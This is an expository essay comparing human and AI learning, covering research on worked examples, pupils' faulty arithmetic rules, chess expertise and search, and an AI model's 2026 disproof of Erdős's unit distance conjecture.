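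The advantage of worked examples shrinks as people learn, and can become a disadvantage. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) followed trade apprentices who were learning to program relay circuits. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples, but after further training they learned more by solving problems. In Sweller and Kalyuga's view, someone who already has a schema gains nothing from reading a solution and has to do extra work to reconcile it with their own method.

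This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Many studies measure mental effort by asking people to rate a task's difficulty, which they may not judge accurately. The recent replication *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* suggests that examples mainly spare learners from shifting between pieces of information rather than from storing them. The reversal could also have a simpler cause. Atkinson and colleagues point out that fast, automatic performance comes from practice, so a learner who already knows the method may just need to use it.

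Under any of these explanations, a person learns in different ways at different times, so the claim that people learn from examples is most accurate for someone new to a type of problem.

### Reminded of the wrong problem

VanLehn, Jones and Chi cite several studies in which students paid more attention to examples than to other forms of instruction. In one, by Jo-Anne LeFevre and Peter Dixon (1986), most participants followed an example even when it contradicted the written instructions.

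Brian Ross showed in 1984 that the story in a problem can mislead novices. He taught people six principles of probability, each with its own story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. According to Gentner and colleagues, he then tested them on problems whose stories resembled the one for the right principle, resembled the one for a wrong principle, or were unrelated to anything they had studied. People did best when the story resembled the one for the right principle, less well when it was unrelated, and worst when it resembled the one for a wrong principle.

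Suppose a drunk man has five keys, one of which opens his door, and after each attempt he forgets which key he tried. The probability that he first gets in on the third attempt is 4/5 × 4/5 × 1/5, or 0.128. The probability that he gets in within three attempts is 1 − (4/5)³, or 0.488. If a student learned the first calculation from this story and then meets the second question in a story about another forgetful man, the similarity between the stories strongly suggests the wrong formula.

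Ross also found (1987) that people could recall the right formula and still put the wrong numbers into it. Suppose a garage has eight cars and five mechanics, and the mechanics take turns, in order of seniority, to pick a car at random. The probability that the three most senior mechanics get the best, second-best and third-best cars, in that order, is 1/(8 × 7 × 6), or 1 in 336. If the cars' owners pick mechanics at random instead, the probability that the first three owners get the three best mechanics in order is 1/(5 × 4 × 3), or 1 in 60. The formula uses the number of things people can choose from, which is now the number of mechanics. Ross's participants tended to match objects in the new problem with similar objects in the example, so they would put the number of cars where it had gone before.

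Other students see which numbers belong where but can't work them out. Reed and Bolstad studied problems about two people sharing a job, which students can solve with the equation

rate₁ × time₁ + rate₂ × time₂ = tasks.

If one person can paint a room in 4 hours and another in 6, the time t they need together satisfies t/4 + t/6 = 1, which gives 2.4 hours. If the first person starts an hour early, the equation becomes (t + 1)/4 + t/6 = 1, where t is now the time after the second person joins, and they finish 1.8 hours after that point. The schema is the same, but the student has to realise that the first person's time is now t + 1. Reed and Bolstad report that students often fail to do this.

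In one experiment, some students studied a simple problem, some a more complex one, and others both. Some groups also received a general set of steps, either with examples or instead of them. All the students then tried to solve eight problems that differed from the simple example in up to three ways. Students with both examples did better than the rest, including those with one example and the general steps, even though several test problems matched neither example exactly. The second example probably showed them which parts of the solution could change.

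Applying an earlier example to a new problem also seems to teach people something about that type of problem, beyond giving them a solution to copy. In *Generalizing From the Use of Earlier Examples in Problem Solving*, Ross and Kennedy gave people two test problems for each of four probability principles. For half of the first problems, they indicated which earlier example might help. People who had received this hint for a principle did better on its second problem, which came without a hint. They were better both at finding the relevant information and at using it.

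### Subtraction rules that give wrong answers

Some pupils who get sums wrong are following a rule carefully. Suppose a pupil works out 52 − 37 in columns. In the units column, 7 is larger than 2, so the pupil should borrow a ten and subtract 7 from 12, but instead subtracts the smaller digit from the larger and writes 5. In the tens column, 5 − 3 is 2, so the pupil gets 25 instead of 15.

The same rule predicts what the pupil will do with sums they have never seen.

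| Sum | Pupil's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 25 | 15 |
| 84 − 29 | 65 | 55 |
| 78 − 35 | 43 | 43 |
| 403 − 128 | 325 | 275 |

The pupil gets the third sum right because no column needs borrowing. A test of only such sums wouldn't reveal the problem, and a teacher who marked the others wrong might think the pupil was careless.

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978) wrote a computer program that explained pupils' mistakes by changing individual steps in the correct procedure. They used it to analyse the subtraction tests of 1,325 schoolchildren and found many whose wrong answers fitted a faulty rule or a combination of faulty rules. Kurt VanLehn later argued that pupils can acquire such rules from correct examples. Children often learn to borrow with two-digit numbers, where the column they borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. These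 examples fit both the correct rule and a faulty rule of always borrowing from the leftmost column. A pupil who learns the faulty rule will get every two-digit subtraction right, but in 365 − 109 will take the ten from the 3 instead of the 6 and write 166 instead of 256.

Brown and VanLehn (1980) proposed that errors can also arise when pupils reach a step they don't know how to do and improvise a way around it, for example by skipping the column or reversing the digits. VanLehn found that many pupils switched between faulty rules from one test to the next, which is easier to explain if they were improvising than if each had learned one firm rule.

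These mistakes are a problem for the view that people follow rules, models match patterns, and following rules is a sign of understanding. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger treats every pair of digits the same way, so the rule has role-filler independence, and it produces answers to sums the pupil has never seen. But the pupil doesn't connect the digits with the amounts they stand for, so doesn't notice that 25 and 37 make 62.

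### The age of the captain

Around 1980, researchers at a mathematics education institute in Grenoble asked primary school pupils how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. Of the 97 pupils, 76 calculated an age from the numbers. Most word problems in school contain just the numbers needed for the answer, so pupils can often succeed by choosing an operation and ignoring the story. This approach fails on the captain problem because no operation on the numbers gives the captain's age.

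Kurt Reusser (1988) describes a pupil's attempt at a similar problem, which asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. The pupil added the numbers and rejected 130 as too old, then subtracted and rejected 120. Dividing gave 25, which seemed a reasonable age. The pupil was really searching, by trying different operations and testing each result. But the pupil tested whether the result could be a shepherd's age, and needed to check whether the number of sheep had anything to do with his age. The Reusser example shows that the quality of a search depends on its test, and that a pupil can search while reading the problem very superficially.

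The pupils may have understood more than their answers suggest. Teachers rarely set questions that have no answer, and a child may think it rude or risky to say that the question makes no sense. Some might have objected if a friend had asked it in the playground. The result is good evidence of how pupils deal with word problems at school, but weaker evidence of what they can understand. Irrelevant numbers can also mislead language models, so the same distinction between competence and performance matters for them.

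### Explaining the steps

Some students learn much more from the same example than others. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked students to think aloud while studying worked examples in mechanics, and compared those who later solved problems well with those who solved them badly. When an example left out the reason for a step, the better students tended to supply one by working out when the step was allowed and connecting it to the principles of mechanics. According to Atkinson and colleagues, they also judged more accurately whether they had understood. When solving problems later, they looked back at the examples less often and for more specific information.

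According to Matuschak's notes, the study had only eight students. The better students may also have explained more because they were already better at physics or more interested in it. Researchers therefore needed to train some students to explain examples and see whether they learned more than students without that training.

In 1998, Alexander Renkl and colleagues tested training in self-explanation, using problems about compound and real interest. Half of the participants had about 15 minutes of training, in which they watched somebody explain the goal and purpose of each step and then practised doing the same. The others practised thinking aloud. Atkinson and colleagues report that the training increased self-explanation by about two standard deviations and improved performance on new problems. Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) tested a longer course of training on 24 university students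 who were new to programming, and it improved both their explanations and their programs. Self-explanation therefore seems to cause some of the learning.

In a study by Mitchell Nathan and colleagues, training in self-explanation improved learning from algebra story problems but not from exercises in solving an equation for x, perhaps because the equations gave students little to explain beyond the procedure. Students who explain a step also end up with information that other students don't have, so LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* tested whether they would learn as much by reading the same explanation. Its preliminary results favoured students who produced their own.

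Few people do this without encouragement. In another study by Renkl, most college students read the examples passively or superficially, and only a minority used an approach associated with success. Some of this minority predicted the next step and then checked it against the printed one. Others worked out the purpose of each step and the principle behind it. Predicting steps is a little like the training of a language model, which also predicts what comes next and is corrected. But a student who predicts a step incorrectly can ask why the prediction was wrong, and may look for the answer outside the example.

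### Sorting problems by principle

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight PhD students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course (the novices) to group physics problems by how they would solve them. The novices tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as sloping planes or springs. The experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy, even when one problem involved a slope and another a spring.

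In a later study, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes, each with more than a hundred students. Many students in the calculus-based course grouped the problems as well as some graduate students did. The original comparison of eight novices with eight experts probably exaggerated how sharply the two groups differ.

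Teaching can also improve how students sort problems. In a 1982 study, Alan Schoenfeld and Douglas Herrmann asked students to sort mathematics problems before and after a month-long course in problem solving. After the course, the students' groupings were more like those of mathematics professors. Atkinson and colleagues describe a quicker approach by Jill Quilici and Richard Mayer, who taught students about three statistical tests. One group saw each test with several different stories, and the same stories appeared with all three tests. The other group saw a single type of story for each test. Only the first group was more likely than students who saw no examples to sort new problems by the test they required. Because the stories didn't predict which test to use, these students had to look for other features that did.

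Describing the structure explicitly can also help. Corral, Quilici and Rutchick (2020) taught students schemas for mathematical word problems, either at the start or only after practice solving problems. Those who began with the schemas did better, especially on far transfer. Examples are sometimes enough, but this result suggests that students don't always learn the structure as well from examples as they would from an explanation.

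### Having to choose the method

The Swedish mathematics educator Johan Lithner distinguishes between imitative and creative reasoning. In imitative reasoning, a pupil recalls an answer or applies a procedure they already have. In creative reasoning, the pupil constructs a method that is new to them and can give mathematical reasons for it. The method needn't be difficult or new to anyone else. A seven-year-old who works out 9 + 6 by moving one from the 6 to the 9 to make 10 + 5 is reasoning creatively if nobody has shown them how.

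Ewa Bergqvist (2007) examined 16 calculus exams from Swedish universities and judged that students could answer about 70% of the questions, and pass 15 of the exams, by imitative reasoning. Her judgements depended on what the students' textbooks contained, since a question that requires creative reasoning from one student may require only memory from another. Similarly, whether a question requires creative reasoning from a language model depends on what its training data contained.

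Bert Jonsson, Lithner and colleagues (2014) compared the two kinds of reasoning in an experiment with Swedish upper-secondary students. One task involved rows of squares made from matches. The first square takes four matches and each further square takes three, so n squares take 3n + 1 matches. One group was given formulas like this to practise with, while the other had to work out a method. A week later, the students who had found their own methods did better on a test, and the difference was greater among those with lower scores on cognitive tests.

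This seems to conflict with Sweller and Cooper's finding that students learned more by studying solutions than by searching for them, but the two findings are compatible if students benefit from working out the structure themselves when they can, and otherwise from seeing somebody else do it. Unlike a worked example, a formula to fill in gives the student the result without showing where it came from, so there is little to explain and no need to think about the squares. The match problem is also easy enough that most students can find a method without overloading their memory.

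Homework also often shows pupils which method to use. If a page is titled "Area of a circle" and contains twelve questions about circles, pupils know which formula to use before they read the questions. Doug Rohrer and colleagues (2020) tested an alternative with 787 pupils in 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida. For about four months, some classes did assignments that mostly grouped problems of the same kind, while others did assignments that mixed different kinds. Both groups then had the same review. On an unannounced test a month later, the classes with mixed practice averaged 61% and the others 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the average pupil with mixed practice did better than about 80% of the other group.

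Mixed practice also spreads each kind of problem over a longer period, which helps memory, so having to choose a method can't explain the whole gap. But the gap's size suggests that many pupils in the other classes had learned to carry out procedures without learning when to use them. Both groups had worked through much the same problems, so counting the examples each pupil had seen would not have revealed the difference.

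### Whether skilled pupils use a different process

Much of this progress could be an improvement in matching. Novices respond to the objects in a problem, such as springs, keys and sheep, while more skilled students respond to conservation laws and the form of an equation. An exemplar model could describe this as a shift of attention from one set of features to the other. In a 1988 study by Laura Novick, even the more expert students were sometimes reminded of an earlier problem that only looked similar, but they were better at judging such matches and gave them up more readily than the others did.

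Checking an answer is harder to describe as matching. A pupil who gets 25 for 52 − 37 can add 37, get 62 instead of 52, and see that something went wrong. The check relies on what subtraction means, not on similarity to earlier problems, so it can expose a wrong answer even when the problem looks exactly like ones the pupil has solved. Many pupils learn "add it back" as one more routine, but even then the routine compares the answer with the problem, which the original match could not do.

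A pupil who starts to check and repair answers has changed process, at least in part, but this isn't a difference in kind, because the same pupil was once a novice who copied. Renkl's participants explained examples far more thoroughly after 15 minutes of training. Since a copying novice can become a checking expert, contrasting the two doesn't show that people and models differ in kind. Nor does the fact that novices copy show that a model is like a human learner. Novices who keep learning begin to check their answers, and anyone defending the likeness would have to show that models do too.

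## Search in chess and in mathematical proof

A pupil who can check an answer can also search for one by trying candidates until one passes. The usual contrast is that people search this way, while language models only match patterns. Psychologists have mainly used chess to study how search and pattern matching work together. Mathematics also provided a case in May 2026, when a language model settled a famous problem in geometry.

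### States, moves and a test of progress

From the 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote programs that solved puzzles and compared them with recordings of people thinking aloud. Their *Human Problem Solving* (1971) describes a person solving a problem as moving through a space of possible states. A state is whatever the person knows about the problem at a given moment. A move turns one state into another, as when someone subtracts 5 from both sides of 3x + 5 = 20 and then knows that 3x = 15. The person has to keep choosing which state to continue from and which move to make until they reach a state that includes the answer.

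A test of progress helps with both choices. A climber in fog can reach the top of a smooth hill by always walking uphill, however wide the hill is, but if the hill has two peaks, the same rule may lead to the lower one. People often use a more specific test, comparing what they have with what they want and looking for a move that reduces the difference. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, for example, they want x alone on one side, so they remove the 5 and then the 3.

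One of the puzzles that Simon and Newell studied replaces the digits of an addition with letters:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

The solver knows that D is 5 and has to find the other nine digits. There are 362,880 ways to assign nine digits to nine letters. Someone who tried five a minute without a break would need about 25 days on average, but many people finish within ten minutes.

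They do this by starting with the columns that leave the fewest possibilities. On the right, 5 + 5 makes T = 0 and carries 1. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, so E plus any carried 1 must be 0 or 10. T is already 0, so E must be 9, with a 1 carried into this column and another carried out. In the leftmost column, 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is greater than 6. R is also odd, because it is the last digit of L + L + 1. Since E is already 9, R is 7.

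Simon and Newell found that people filled in the letters in roughly this order. These people searched with hardly any trial and error, because their knowledge of arithmetic ruled out most assignments before they considered them.

### How soon unguided search becomes impossible

People can't try many possibilities even when a problem is small. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Four discs have only 81 possible arrangements, but Simon and Newell report that adults find the puzzle difficult. Five discs have 243, and most people find that version very difficult until they discover a method.

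In chess, the number of possibilities grows much faster. A player often has about 30 legal moves. Looking three moves ahead for each side means six choices in a row, which can lead to 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. From their recordings, Simon and Newell estimated that people consider about ten states a minute, so considering all these positions would take almost 140 years. A player who considers only two moves at each turn has 64 final positions, which would take less than seven minutes.

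A faster computer can look only a little further ahead, because each additional move multiplies the work by about 30. The only lasting solution is to ignore most moves, which is safe only if the player can tell which ones to ignore.

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for the source of this ability by asking chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. They usually followed one line of play until they could judge the result, then went back to the position on the board and started another. Simon and Newell attribute this habit to people's small short-term memory. A computer can keep a long list of half-explored positions and always continue from the most promising one, which is more efficient. This difference in method comes from a difference in the amount of memory, so two solvers can search in different ways without differing in kind.

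De Groot found that chess masters were better than weaker players at picking moves worth examining. He had expected masters to examine more moves or to look much further ahead, but found no large difference in either.

### What chess masters recognise

De Groot also found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then set it up again almost perfectly. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On average, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player 8 and the beginner 4.

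The players then saw positions in which the same pieces stood on random squares. The master did no better than the beginner, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real games. So the master didn't have an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that experienced players remember familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", rather than individual pieces. A castled king with its pawns, for example, might take up one place in memory instead of five.

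Chase and Simon's results make it unlikely that the master just remembered the games. In a further test with nine new positions, the master recognised four, always within a second, but recalled 83% of the pieces in those and 79% in the other five. Knowing smaller patterns that recur in many games was evidently enough to recall most of a position.

Chase and Simon tested only three people, and later research changed several details. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) accept that the original theory underestimated the size of chunks. Players in the first experiments set up the positions by hand, and chunks seemed smaller because players could hold only so many pieces at once. When players used a computer instead, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces. Stronger players also had a small advantage on random positions, perhaps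 because even a random arrangement sometimes contains a familiar group.

The original theory also had trouble explaining how quickly experts store new positions. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions for five seconds each, then asked them to recall the positions. Strong players remembered more than the theory predicted. Gobet and Simon proposed that frequently recurring chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and open places for pieces that vary. A template is a schema, like ax + b = c, so a player can recognise a position's type without having seen that exact position before.

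Players start to develop this kind of recognition as beginners. According to PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development*, beginners in a newer study also recalled more pieces from real positions than from nonsensical ones.

### How recognition guides search

Chase and Simon proposed that players use remembered patterns of pieces to choose moves, because each pattern is linked in memory to moves that often work in such positions. A player who recognises a pattern thinks of these moves and imagines playing one. The imagined position contains further patterns, which bring possible replies to mind, and the process repeats. On this account, the player matches patterns at every step of the search, and would otherwise have to consider 30 moves at every turn.

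The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that chess skill depends more on looking ahead than on memory. In a 1982 experiment, he and Robert Reynolds showed players random positions. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker players did, but chose better moves. If skill came only from recognising what was on the board, this advantage should have disappeared. Gobet and Simon reply that a few moves from a random position can lead to one with familiar patterns, so recognition could still help during the search. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a memory test on the starting position can no longer count against it.

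Familiar patterns can also make a strong player miss the best move. Gobet and Simon describe a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma in which players tended to choose a familiar way to force checkmate even when a shorter, less common one was available. The advanced programming students Soloway and Ehrlich studied made a similar mistake with programs that broke the usual conventions.

Stronger players do look further ahead, though. By 1998, several studies had found small differences in depth. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues found clearer ones in a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. They fitted a model to people's moves that searches possible continuations and scores each position by patterns such as three pieces in a row. As players gained expertise, the model had to look further ahead to match their moves. The experts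 were also better at reconstructing positions from memory.

This study estimates search depth with a model, since nobody can directly count the moves a player imagines. But it corrects the impression from de Groot's work that experts only see better and don't search more. Recognition and search both improve with practice, and better recognition probably allows deeper search because the player wastes less time on bad moves.

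### Chess networks with and without search

Chess programs have combined pattern matching with search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a neural network to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a search procedure to explore the consequences of those moves. It beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

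Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested how well a network could play without search. They trained it to predict Stockfish's estimates of how good each legal move was in positions from 10 million games. The network then played whichever move it rated highest. In 2024 they reported that it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

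The network could not have memorized every position it faced, because chess games soon reach positions that have never occurred before. So something close to matching can produce very strong play on new cases. But the network benefited from the huge amount of search Stockfish had done to produce the training estimates. People do something similar when they first compute an answer and later know it on sight.

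A program can also look ahead internally even if nobody has written a search procedure for it. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on puzzles in which one line of play was clearly best. A simple classifier could use the network's internal activity as it chose a move to predict, with 92% accuracy, the move it should make after the opponent's reply. When the researchers altered the activity associated with the square of that later move, the network often failed to find the right first move.

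This suggests that the network considered the later move when choosing the first one. The experiment doesn't show that it compares many alternatives, as AlphaZero's search procedure does, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the network solved. Still, the absence of a search program doesn't mean that a network can only react to the current position. A reasoning model can also write down an attempt, see that it fails and try another.

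### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 unit apart, given a certain number of points on a flat surface. Five points form ten pairs, and at most seven of them can be 1 unit apart, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. Nobody knows the exact maximum for large numbers of points, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows as the number of points increases.

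A row of *n* points spaced 1 unit apart has *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2*n*, because each point inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1. A finer grid has more, because some diagonals also have length 1. If the spacing is 1/5, a point that is 3 steps across and 4 steps up is at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point can then have 12 neighbours at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/√65, each point can have 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

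| Spacing of the grid | Possible neighbours at distance 1 | Pairs at distance 1 in a 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

The finest grid does slightly worse than the middle one because more of the possible neighbours fall outside it. With more points, it becomes worth using an even finer grid. By choosing the spacing well, Erdős got at least

*n*^(1 + C/log log *n*)

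pairs, where C is a constant. The term log log *n* grows extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 2.6 for a million points and 5.4 for 10¹⁰⁰ points. But it does grow without limit, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the exponent must approach 1 as *n* grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is much higher, about *n*^(4/3). To disprove the conjecture, someone had to find arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however small.

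On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had done this (OpenAI, 2026). It was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built for mathematics, and OpenAI had given it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof, along with individual comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

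### From the square grid to larger number systems

Erdős's grid is easier to extend if we treat its points as numbers. The point *a* steps across and *b* steps up becomes *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. If *a* and *b* are whole numbers, *a* + *bi* is called a Gaussian integer, and mathematicians can multiply and factorise Gaussian integers much as they do whole numbers.

Some ordinary primes break into a pair of factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). To find a point at distance √65 from the origin, choose one factor of 5 and one factor of 13 and multiply them:

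(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*

(2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*

The product of 5 and 13 can be written as 4² + 7² or 8² + 1². Each further prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of choices. With 5, 13 and 17, the distance is √1105 and each point can have 32 neighbours. But the primes have to get larger, so the circle of neighbours quickly becomes too wide for the grid, and Erdős's exponent falls back towards 1.

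The new proof gets more choices from the same prime by changing the number system. Besides *i*, one can add numbers such as √5 and everything that arithmetic produces from them. Mathematicians call the result a number field, and its degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its members. The field of numbers of the form *a* + *bi* has degree 2. Adding √5 makes the degree 4, because a typical member is then *a* + *b*√5 + *ci* + *di*√5.

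In the Gaussian integers, the prime 101 breaks into only one pair of factors, 10 + *i* and 10 − *i*. Alon and colleagues use an example that adds the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 to the Gaussian integers. In this system, which has degree 64, 101 breaks into 32 pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2³² combinations, more than four billion. Not all are usable, because factors in such systems don't always correspond to actual numbers, but the number lost has a known limit.

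A system of higher degree also has more points, so extra neighbours alone aren't enough. Suppose each increase in the degree doubled the number of neighbours and multiplied the number of points by 1,000. After *f* increases, there would be *n* = 1,000^*f* points, each with 2^*f* neighbours. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point would have about *n*^0.1 neighbours, and the number of pairs would grow like *n*^1.1. These figures are invented, but they show why the exponent can stay above 1 as long as both factors stay fixed.

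The remaining difficulty is to find number systems of higher and higher degree in which the drawbacks don't start to grow faster. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences of such systems. The proof treats the members of each system as points in a space of many dimensions, keeps those within a limited region, and flattens them onto a plane. It uses systems in which a number that has length 1 in one of these dimensions has length 1 in all of them, so the unit distances remain after the flattening.

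The original proof didn't specify how far above 1 the exponent was. In the example with 101, Alon and colleagues get an excess of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, refined every step and raised the excess to 0.014. The construction beats a square grid only with an enormous number of points. Understanding AI shows a similar arrangement of 1,345 points with 5,916 pairs at distance 1, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632 such pairs.

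### Which parts were already known

Most of the proof's components were already in the literature, including the work of Golod and Shafarevich. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to find numbers with the right factors, though for another purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built sequences of number systems in which infinitely many primes break up completely, which is more than the proof requires. Other mathematicians had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres.

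Alon and colleagues identify the use of systems of ever higher degree as new in this setting. Earlier researchers had counted numbers of length 1 within one system at a time. Sawin explains that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other suitable system and then adding more points gives Erdős's old exponent again. A mathematician who tried a few systems would therefore conclude that the choice made no difference. In Simon and Newell's terms, the test of progress would have shown no improvement until the searcher made a much larger change.

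Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly tried to disprove the conjecture with number systems of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he finds such constructions intimidating because they take a long time and often fail. He warns against calling a finished proof obvious, since there were many ways to set this one up and most would not have worked.

The model's proof was also more complicated than necessary. It used many primes at once, but Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough. It therefore seems unlikely that the model had copied a polished argument.

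### Why nobody had found it before

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says a good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant number theory to see that the systems they needed existed. Only the last is specialist knowledge. The others concern where to look and how long to keep looking. Erdős's belief in the conjecture discouraged people from looking in the right place.

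Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group of experts like the nine could have found a counterexample if they had worked on it for as long as they spent studying the model's solution. But they had no particular reason to try. Her claim is hard to test because they now know that a counterexample exists, which is itself a hint, and the radiation experiments showed how much a hint can help.

Daniel Litt says that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best independent AI results have come from running a model on whole lists of problems and seeing which ones it solves. We can learn little about how often the model fails from successes selected this way. Wood adds that AI systems also produce convincing but incorrect proofs. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI later found that the model solved this particular problem about half the time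 with the largest computing budget. The solution was therefore not a rare fluke, but we can't infer the model's success rate on the other problems from this figure.

The model's written reasoning looks like a search guided by recognition. Arul Shankar, who read it, says the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. When it reached the crucial idea, it slowed down and worked through the details methodically. A chess master does something similar when dismissing several moves at a glance and then examining one carefully. The similarity is only suggestive, because written reasoning may leave out much of what happens inside a model, but the steps Shankar describes amount to a search.

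### Measuring how hard a proof is to find

W. T. Gowers, a Fields medalist, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim that this happened.

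To make the comparison more precise, Gowers suggests measuring how much help an expert would need to find a proof. Suppose the help consists of *k* yes-or-no choices, and the expert then needs time *t* to complete the proof. An expert without help could try every combination of choices, and there are 2^*k* of them. Gowers therefore proposes a measure such as

2^*k* + *t*.

A proof that needs 10 choices and 1,000 units of time has a difficulty of 2¹⁰ + 1,000, or 2,024. A proof that needs 20 choices but only 100 units of time has a difficulty of 2²⁰ + 100, or 1,048,676. The second proof takes a tenth of the time once the expert knows what to do, but it is about 500 times as difficult overall. This matches the common experience that a proof can be easy to follow and still very hard to discover.

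For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. That is a single yes-or-no choice, but Gowers would count it as more than one because few people expected the conjecture to be false. He had thought about the problem a little and never tried to disprove it. Sawin suggested a later hint, which would be to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the list of hints would be fairly short. He thinks it would be longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, which asks how few different distances *n* points can have.

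Nobody has measured *k* for either proof, and Gowers says he is speculating. The measure also depends on who counts as an expert, since a specialist in number theory would need different hints from a specialist in geometry. A model trained on both subjects may need fewer than either. Understanding AI reports that, soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint. Under Gowers's measure, we would expect this kind of result from a system that has the necessary knowledge but is less able to choose a direction.

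Gowers concludes that any remaining advantage of human mathematicians is almost certainly quantitative. People may still find some proofs more efficiently, but he doubts that anyone could identify a mathematical ability that current models lack in principle. If he is right, people and models don't differ in kind in the range of problems they can solve, though they may solve them by different processes. He expects AI to keep improving at mathematics, so he doesn't think the present gap will last.

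### Solutions that were already in the literature

People had reason to doubt such claims. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a misrepresentation, because his website listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that were already published. Weil deleted the post.

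GPT-5 had done something useful, because it is hard to find a solution that the keeper of the list has missed. It also requires recognising the solution in a paper that may state the problem in different terms. But the solution was already in the literature, so the episode was evidence that GPT-5 could find existing solutions, not that it could solve new problems.

The unit distance result, by contrast, was very probably generalisation. Many mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so an earlier solution is very unlikely to have been overlooked, and the specialists who traced the proof's sources found its components but no earlier version of the whole. The model still relied on retrieval, since it had to recall results from number theory before it could combine them. Victor Wang thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna,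 and Wood notes that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work.

Smaller results had come before. In January 2026, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and a friend used GPT-5.2 and a system called Aristotle to produce what Understanding AI describes as the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. Two days after OpenAI's announcement in May, Google reported that its system had solved nine Erdős problems, two of which had been open for more than 50 years.

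Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve explicitly combines search with pattern matching. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, another program scores the results, and the system builds on the better versions. It has improved on the best known answers to some mathematical problems. But a person first has to turn the problem into something a program can score, so people still do part of what Simon and Newell called constructing the problem space.

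### Combining known ideas and having new ones

Choosing a search space can matter more than searching it. Simon and Newell give the example of a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players, where someone has to arrange the pairings so that there are as few matches as possible. Searching all possible pairings would be hopeless. The hard part is thinking to count losers instead. Each match eliminates one player and 108 players have to go, so every arrangement takes exactly 108 matches.

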